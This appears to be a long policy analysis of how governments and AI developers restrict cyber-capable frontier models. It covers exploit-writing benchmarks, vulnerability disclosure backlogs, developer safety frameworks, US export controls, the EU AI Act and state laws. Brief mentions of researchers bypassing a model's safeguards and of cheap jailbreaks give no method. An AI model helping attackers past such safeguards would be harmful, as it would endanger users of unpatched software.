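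The open-weight models did clearly worse on a harder test. *php2shell*, a late-October post by the security firm Hacktron, describes giving five models a working exploit for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The models had to adapt the exploit to a realistic server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working locally but couldn't break into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step.

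This result covers only one task, and Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show when open-weight models caught up with the model Anthropic withheld in April. It does suggest that the best closed models still had a useful lead on difficult exploits more than 200 days later.

Anthropic's restraint could do little to slow its rivals' research. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes attacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that only wants a better coding assistant may therefore also end up with a better hacking tool. Progress was also speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports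 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

### What defenders did with the time

Most of the figures on Glasswing's results come from Anthropic or its partners. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners did much of the counting. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it is a count of repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

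Anthropic publishes more detail about its own scans of open-source software. The model produces a list of possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them. Anthropic then reports the confirmed ones to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings directly.

By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. The model was good at spotting flaws but overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

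The May totals come from Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains and include flaws found by all Claude models.

| Open-source findings, counted by Anthropic | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
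| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic probably misses some fixes, because maintainers can patch a flaw without announcing it, but it was reporting flaws several times faster than maintainers were known to be fixing them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details. The figures support his complaint about patches. Withholding the details is easier to defend, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the restriction kept little from attackers, who could already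 find the same flaws with other models.

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws about three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had said that 88 had public advisories. Ten others were missing from the ledger even though they had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline for disclosure. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through all the possible flaws at its early pace. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and at that rate it would need more than four years to report the roughly 33,000 that remain. Many of them will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but someone still has to check each one.

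Garrity also noticed that maintainers had sometimes released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. Some of them had probably found it independently. In one case another security company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers could therefore also have found some of these flaws without access to Mythos.

### Why the patch has to arrive first

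A flaw remains dangerous until the people running the software install a fix. Before they can, someone has to find, confirm and report the flaw, and a maintainer has to write and release a patch. A head start protects users only if all of this happens before an attacker can find and exploit the same flaw.

Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, and maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported. Several maintainers told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

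Suppose it takes one week to confirm a flaw, two weeks to patch it and 30 days for the patch to reach most users, a total of 51 days. Only the two-week figure is a real estimate. If Mythos Preview found the flaw on 7 April, most users would have the patch by 28 May, well before GLM-5.3's planned release but at least four weeks after GPT-5.5 became available. If it found the flaw after 8 July, most users would not have the patch even by GLM-5.3's planned release. The example also assumes that someone starts work on the flaw immediately, which did not happen for most of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's queue.

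Releasing a patch also creates a risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the maintainer fixed and attack users who haven't updated. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details, but it can't hide the patch. Better models help attackers make this comparison faster, but they do little for a hospital that can't take its systems offline to install an update.

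The PHP flaws in Hacktron's test show how long this last stage can take. PHP runs on roughly 69% of websites whose server-side language outsiders can identify. A vetted researcher found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and worked with PHP's maintainers on a patch, but Hacktron expects some systems to stay vulnerable for months or years. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report cited by CyberScoop that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

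Companies patched their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that maintainers' limited time slowed progress more than limited access to Mythos Preview did.

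Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from early June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patched software to users. It later set up a fund, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. One of the fund's priorities is patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects.

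The restriction still gave some defenders a head start. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, attackers would have had it at the same time as Mozilla, and Anthropic admitted in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Organisations that could quickly repair their own products gained the most. People who depended on overstretched volunteers for repairs gained much less, because a comparable model was on sale before most of the patches existed.

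### What developers promise if a rival goes ahead

Leading developers publish policies on the safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all left some room to do less if their rivals do less.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience its customers and protect hardly anyone if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

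The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework say that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer takes them. The company therefore presents these precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. This is reasonable for protecting model weights, for instance, since one company's excellent security doesn't help much if thieves can steal an equivalent model from another. But "may depend" is a weak commitment, whereas OpenAI at least lists conditions that outsiders can hold it to.

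In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over how others build the technology.

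Six weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview anyway, so a company can show restraint without an unconditional promise. But restricting a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because the company can still sell access to vetted customers and train the next model. GPT-5.5's arrival also shows that the condition for a pause might rarely hold. If a 23-day lead doesn't count as significant, Anthropic would have had no duty to pause even when it had the strongest cyber model in the world.

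All these clauses let each company justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. Suppose xAI releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own, Google DeepMind could note that the industry has not adopted strict ones, and Anthropic could decide that it has no significant lead. Every company would have followed its policy, and safeguards would be weaker everywhere. A developer looking for an excuse could have cited FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini as early as July.

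OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this down, because OpenAI can't match the worst developer. But it still allows a large drop. If strong safeguards score 10 and the rival's score 3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 4, provided it judged that the drop added little risk. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, under pressure from customers who want fewer refusals.

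Anthropic does not appear to have used this reasoning when it released Fable 5. In May it said it would make such models generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5 with new classifiers. The release came only 18 days after Anthropic said that no company had adequate safeguards. The classifiers may have been ready by then, but outsiders can't tell how much competition from GPT-5.5 affected the decision.

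### When two leading firms restrict access

OpenAI imposed a similar restriction on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and one that none of its earlier models had received. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full cyber features.

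Anthropic and OpenAI were already choosing who could use their strongest cyber tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI had been vetting security researchers before Fable 5 came out, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

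Restricting both leading models can achieve far more than restricting one, because attackers can no longer switch between them. If Mythos and Astra are about equally useful to an attacker, Anthropic's restriction achieves little until OpenAI restricts its model too, so each company has a good argument for waiting for the other.

How much the two restrictions achieve together depends on how capable the best unrestricted model is. The testing company Vals compared DeepSeek's open-weight model with an OpenAI model for trusted partners on two simulated corporate networks. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model. If these completion rates were typical of real attacks, restricting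 both leading companies' models would hardly matter.

In Hacktron's test, by contrast, no open-weight model could adapt the PHP exploit. The firm also says that nearly all the recent high-profile exploits came from researchers with access to frontier models, many of them through OpenAI's vetted-access programme, and that it had seen nothing comparable from open models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because criminals, unlike researchers, generally don't publish their exploits. Hacktron also suggests that PHP hasn't faced mass attacks partly because stolen data is often hard to turn into money and hackers risk prison. The two tests are compatible if open-weight models can handle fairly routine attacks but not the hardest exploits. In that case, the restrictions together mainly limit the attacks that do the most damage.

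Neither company can force a third to restrict its models, and antitrust law may limit how far they can coordinate. But other developers can copy the practice. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason for holding back weights before, Baptista and Chen report. On 17 August, while Z.AI was still holding back the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

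## Rules that apply to every developer with the same capability

OpenAI and Anthropic can each restrict their own models, but not those of xAI or Moonshot AI. A government can write one rule for every developer in its jurisdiction. The hard part is defining which models the rule covers, because the officials writing it have not seen most of them yet.

### How a rule decides which models it covers

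Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a typical language model, this is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a rule based on compute will apply. Nobody has to run the model or agree on what counts as dangerous. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth of that in three years, and a fixed threshold will miss it. Distillation causes the same problem, since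 a copy can need far less compute than the original. Compute also doesn't reflect safeguards, so a compute test treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike because they share an underlying model.

A rule based on measured capability avoids most of these errors. A rule covering any model that could complete AISI's 32-step cyber range would have applied to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by July to four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 as well. Nobody would have had to update the rule or know how much compute each developer used.

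Officials would have to decide how often a model must succeed for the rule to apply. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. If the rule required at least five successes in ten, a model with a true success rate of 60% would fall short in about 17% of tests, while a model with a true rate of 40% would qualify in about 37%. More attempts would reduce these errors but take longer and cost more. The result also depends on whether safeguards are on and how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule has no reason to try hard when testing its own model.

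Revenue is much easier to check. A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, which is reasonable if the rule only requires companies to publish safety plans. But it makes little sense in a rule meant to keep a capability from attackers, because a small laboratory with almost no revenue can publish the weights of a dangerous model, which attackers can then use instead of the restricted ones.

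Officials can also designate a model after examining it, which lets them cover a small, efficiently trained model that falls below a compute threshold. But broad discretion can turn a general rule into a series of company-specific controls. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal reduce that risk but slow officials down.

### The American control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control on model weights. It added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the export-control list for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

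AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, sets out a rule that required companies to get a licence before exporting certain AI model weights to any country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility outside China and other restricted countries.

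The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, so on paper it reached many foreign developers. But BIS would have struggled to prove which chips a laboratory in China had used.

The rule exempted open-weight models. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exemption as consistent with its general practice. Oddly, an American company needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, and would probably not get it, but could publish the same weights worldwide without one.

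Law firms generally summarised another exemption as covering closed models weaker than the best open one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that it applied even to closed models above 10^26 operations. The text as AGORA reproduces it is more complicated, because it doesn't compare the two models' abilities directly. BIS or the developer had to

1. find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks";
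2. estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that capable;
3. check whether the closed model used fewer operations than that.

The control did not apply to a closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was above the basic threshold. The exemption could grow as open models improved, without a new rule.

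But suppose an efficient laboratory publishes a model as good as the closed model after using only 5 × 10^25 operations. Under a literal reading of the exemption, the number of operations needed for that performance is now at most 5 × 10^25. The closed model used four times as many, so it needs a licence even though anyone can download an equally good one. The exemption works worst when open developers train efficiently, which is also when a control on closed models protects least.

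A control meant to prevent cyberattacks needs a comparison of models based on cyber tasks, because a model's average on widely used tests is a poor measure of its skill at hacking. Kimi K3, for example, could do much of a network attack but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

Even so, the rule made the availability of other models part of the legal test. A developer could also ask BIS to confirm that its model fell outside the control. Anthropic had no comparable way to find out in advance that Fable 5 would need a licence.

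The rule would not have stopped the use that Amazon reported. BIS wanted people abroad to keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, and it imposed no new restrictions on that access. The rule was meant to control where the weights were, so that a foreign government or thief could not copy them. It also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners, so Anthropic's permanent foreign staff could have worked with controlled weights without a licence. Lutnick's letter did not exempt them at first.

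### When the American control ended

The Diffusion Rule did not end in May 2025, although some accounts say it did. Morrison Foerster more accurately describes BIS as having "initiated" a rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* is easy to misread because its headline announces a rescission, while its text reports only that Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

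The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later examined that announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it accepted the Commerce Department's position that the rescission was still only planned, and noted that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also considered the instruction not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not sent this one.

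In its mid-year update, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS had not yet formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. BIS did so in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). That rule removed ECCN 4E091 and the related control on foreign-made weights.

ECCN 4E091, a general control on model weights, was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department had chosen not to enforce that control, and it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic alone. This requirement also covered hosted access.

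Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers, so it doesn't replace the control on weights. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. The White House once equated 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips, which puts the limit at roughly 760 chips.

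The rule could still affect a few hosted models. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the limit includes computing power rented to a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (a company from one of the listed countries). An AI developer that serves Chinese businesses from a data centre in Malaysia could therefore mean that the centre's chip supplier needs a licence. But the requirement depends on the customer and the amount of computing power, so it is the same for a harmless translation model as for a highly capable hacking model.

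The United States now has no general export control on closed model weights or on foreigners' use of hosted models. Officials can still try to stop that use at short notice with an "is informed" letter, though its legal basis is uncertain. The November rule gives BIS a similar power over chips, letting it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular data centre.

### How the EU can restrict one model under a general law

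The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such capabilities.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include benchmark results, model size and how many people and businesses use the model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can exempt the model if it agrees.

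Article 55 gives every developer in the category the same duties. Each developer must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, and they apply to Chinese and American companies that place such a model on the European market.

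Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer of a single model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk-reducing measures only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

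These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so they did not apply to the June dispute. Like Lutnick's order, a European order to withdraw Fable 5 would have affected only one company. But Anthropic would already have known that its model was in a regulated category and what its duties were, and it could have challenged the order in the EU's courts.

Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to check whether rival models pose the same risk. If Anthropic's model and OpenAI's are equally capable, both companies have the same duties, and neither can escape them by arguing that the other's model is available. This avoids a problem with policies in which developers reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival does. But the Commission could still withdraw one model and leave an equally capable one on sale, and attackers could then switch to it, as they could in June. A recall would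 also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

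SB 53 also has a rule about added risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that the same instructions are in a library book, but not that a rival's model would provide them, which is the right baseline for a law that covers all the rivals.

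New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and uses the same two figures. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. The 2025 version also covered some models distilled from frontier models, which would have closed one of the gaps in a compute threshold.

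| Law | Models and developers covered | Open-weight models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, removed in November 2026 | Closed models above 10^26 operations, with an exemption that depended on the best open model | Exempt | BIS could refuse a licence to export the weights, but the rule left API access alone |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Covered | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
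| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Covered | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Covered | None |

The two state laws would help officials learn about a dangerous model but would not restrict it. A developer that publishes its plans and reports incidents can comply with both laws and still sell a model that is excellent at hacking.

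### When each kind of control makes sense

The June order and the Diffusion Rule are good examples of how differently the two kinds of control work in practice.

| | Company-specific control | Capability-wide control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, as in June 2026 | Months; companies had four months before they had to comply with the Diffusion Rule |
| Evidence needed | That one model poses an unacceptable risk | That a class of models does, plus a test that identifies the class |
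| Notice | Little or none | Usually a published text and a chance to comment |
| Foreign models | Untouched, unless officials have jurisdiction over the developer and name it | Covered if they enter the market or depend on controlled chips |
| Open-weight models | Future releases only | Future releases only, and none if the rule exempts them |
| Cost of a mistake | Falls on one developer and its customers, who may find a substitute | Falls on the whole industry, and customers have fewer substitutes |
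| Reversal | 18 days for the June order | 18 months from the announcement to the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule |

The last row makes general rules look harder to undo than they are. BIS used a press release to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and companies could act on that immediately. But the rule stayed in force for another year and a half, and the government could in principle have resumed enforcing it.

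A company-specific control makes the most sense when the danger is specific to one company. If thieves are copying a developer's weights, officials have no reason to restrict its competitors. The same is true of a jailbreak that gives users access to an ability no other model has. In both cases, the control can end when the developer fixes the problem.

Restricting a single company's model can also make sense if that model is far ahead of the rest, but only while the lead lasts. Suppose the government had restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and announced a general rule the same day, with the same four months' notice as the Diffusion Rule. GPT-5.5 was publicly available within 23 days, so for the next 99 days the order would have covered one model while a comparable one was on sale. Officials could have restricted GPT-5.5 in the meantime by sending OpenAI a letter too. BIS did something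 similar with chips in 2022, when it wrote to the main American suppliers about six weeks before publishing general rules.

Once several models can do the same harmful task, a general rule is usually better than restricting one company, provided the government can enforce it against most of the models' developers. But a general rule also hurts defenders more, because they can't switch to an equally good model. Officials should therefore be more certain of the danger before imposing one, and should give vetted defenders access from the start.

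If a good open-weight model can already do the task, neither a restriction on one company nor a rule for every developer will prevent much. Officials would do better to help software maintainers release patches and to get users to install them.

### Whether officials must compare models before acting

An order against one model protects very little if other models can do the same thing, so it would be sensible to require officials to check whether they can. Parts of US law already come close to requiring this. The Export Control Reform Act states that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item. Section 4817, one of the provisions Lutnick relied on, requires the process for identifying emerging technologies to take account of their development abroad and of how well controls would limit their spread.

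The export regulations have also long contained a procedure for deciding whether an item has "foreign availability". Officials ask whether a foreign alternative is of comparable quality, whether buyers can get it, and whether there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective. For software, the quantity hardly matters, because anyone can copy it, but the other two questions are the right ones to ask about AI models.

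Only foreign supply counts under these provisions, so Kimi K2.7 would count but GPT-5.5 would not, although an attacker who has lost Fable 5 can use either. This gap matters little when BIS controls an item regardless of who makes it, because the American alternatives are then under the same control, but it matters a great deal when BIS restricts one company by letter, because the letter doesn't cover other American companies' models.

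Maldonado proposes the clearest comparison requirement in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a July 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argues that before restricting an American closed model, the government should show that open-weight and foreign systems don't already have the capability. If they do, she writes, the restriction "delivers no security gain" and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. That is slightly too strong, since the restriction will make some attackers give up or lose a few days, but the gain is small on easy tasks like those in the Amazon report.

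Maldonado's test also leaves out rival American models. Suppose Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 can both do something that no foreign or open-weight model can. The government would pass her test and could restrict Fable 5 alone, but attackers could still use GPT-5.5. For a company-specific order, the comparison should include every model that will remain available afterwards. If officials restrict all the American models at once, her narrower comparison is right.

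Before they act, officials could try the reported task on the leading alternative models. One success would show that another model can do it. This check need not take weeks, since Anthropic was already claiming on the day of the order that other public models found the same flaws. Officials could object that they can't establish in an emergency that no other model can do the task, because that takes a lot of careful testing. A good rule would therefore let the government impose a short order after the basic check, and require a fuller comparison before extending it.

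A comparison requirement could also become an excuse for never acting. Each developer could point to another company's model, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. Officials can avoid this by using the comparison to choose the type of control. If equivalent models are available from companies they can regulate, officials should restrict all of those models or none.

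*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for Congress to create an independent agency for AI security reviews. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, would have the agency examine every frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, the agency could carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish a written finding within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

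The agency would match its response to the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, it could require a patch and monitoring.
- If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the developer might have to limit access and keep better records of use.
- A high-risk capability behind weak safeguards could lead to temporary restrictions.
- Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

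This would have given officials more choices in June, but it would not have settled the main dispute. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the right response to the Amazon bypass was a patch. Officials who saw the bypass as a sign that Fable 5's safeguards might fail more badly would have chosen temporary restrictions or an emergency order.

Rasser's proposal doesn't require the agency to compare the model with its rivals. The agency would have examined all the leading American models before their release, so it could use those results to check a new claim quickly. Congress could require the comparison by adding a single sentence.

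The most serious objection to Rasser's plan is that mandatory reviews would delay releases. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, while Chinese developers releasing models abroad would not have to wait. Rasser replies that the review would mostly run alongside tests that developers already do. He is also right that companies can plan around a scheduled review far more easily than around a sudden shutdown, but he gives no estimate of how often reviews would overrun.

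Others worry that AI companies would come to control the agency. Rasser answers that the June order already depended on a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing outside evaluators and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

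President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes a much lighter approach. According to Rasser, it directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary system for testing frontier models up to 30 days before release. Classified benchmarks make it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but they prevent the developer from checking its own results. The order could give the government the data to compare developers fairly, but it doesn't require officials to do so before restricting a model. Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump signed the order.

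Maldonado wants Congress to turn the June order into a statute so that a future president can't easily cancel its testing scheme. That would not by itself provide the written notice, time to fix problems and right of appeal that she also wants. Because the order disclaims mandatory licensing, it contains no rules for when the government may withhold permission, and Congress would have to write those separately.

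The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would strengthen the legal basis for controlling a hosted model by giving BIS authority over remote access. But BIS could use that authority to write to one company as easily as to publish a rule for all of them, so the Act would make orders like the one in June easier to defend but no more effective. Rasser distinguishes between giving officials the power to act and making sure that someone competent has checked the evidence. Congress could do both in one bill by allowing BIS to restrict a single hosted model only for a short period and only after testing the alternatives.

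## Effects on rivals, customers and the reporting of flaws

An order against one developer can shift business to its competitors even if it stops few attackers. It also changes what companies expect to happen when someone reports a flaw.

### Where the business goes

Some customers need the missing model's abilities immediately and buy a substitute. Others lose nothing but decide that relying on one supplier is risky, so they start paying for a second. Sellers of substitutes may lose their new customers when the model returns, but a company that has put effort into approving a second supplier will probably keep it.

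In competition economics, the diversion ratio is the share of a company's lost sales that goes to a particular rival. Suppose 100 customers each spend $100 a month on Fable 5 when it disappears. Sixty fall back on Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, 30 move to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10 stop. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, according to *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), and GPT-5.5 was about half the price of Fable 5. If the remaining customers use as many tokens as before, Anthropic's monthly revenue from the original 100 falls from $10,000 to $3,000, while OpenAI gains about $1,500. A rival's added sales can therefore be much smaller than the restricted company's loss.

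Contracts would be the best evidence of the effect on customers, especially cancellations, renewals and new clauses that let a customer leave if a government withdraws the model. The June figures on revenue, card payments and OpenRouter traffic are consistent with a brief loss of business, but they don't show whether individual customers moved from one supplier to another. Some large companies had a separate reason to avoid Fable 5. Masnick notes that they could no longer negotiate for Anthropic to keep none of their data.

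Investors' reactions are harder to observe. Anthropic and OpenAI were still considering stock-market listings in September, according to New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), so neither had a public share price in June. Amazon did, but its share price also reflects its shops, advertising and cloud business. Private funding rounds could show whether investors demanded a lower price because of the order, although many other things affect those prices too.

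### Amazon's three interests

Amazon, whose report set off the order, is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Its cloud division supplies Anthropic with computing power, and Amazon also develops the competing Nova models.

These interests conflict. A shutdown reduces the value of Amazon's investment and may reduce the computing power that Anthropic buys. Amazon gains if enough customers move to Nova, and it can also earn money from other developers' models, which it rents out through its Bedrock service. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that Bedrock carried OpenAI's new model during the model's restricted release. But Bedrock also sells Claude, so a customer who switches from Claude to another model there may bring Amazon little extra revenue. A company would not usually try to damage a rival that it partly owns and supplies.

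The report has a straightforward public-interest explanation. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on a model that anyone could use, and Amazon's cloud hosts many systems that attackers might target. An article from the think tank CEPA says the White House described its source as "a highly credible trusted partner" and the order as a last resort. Other companies also contacted officials, so Amazon's commercial interests can't explain all the warnings.

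Even so, officials should be careful with a report from a competitor. It can be accurate and still mislead them if the competitor tested only someone else's model. Officials needed to know whether the same prompts worked on Amazon's own model, Nova, and whether Amazon had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before reporting it. CEPA notes that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, but does not claim that this motivated the report.

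### OpenAI's restricted release

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government also limited access to an OpenAI model. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to only about 20 partners. The preview also included the two cheaper models in the series, Terra and Luna.

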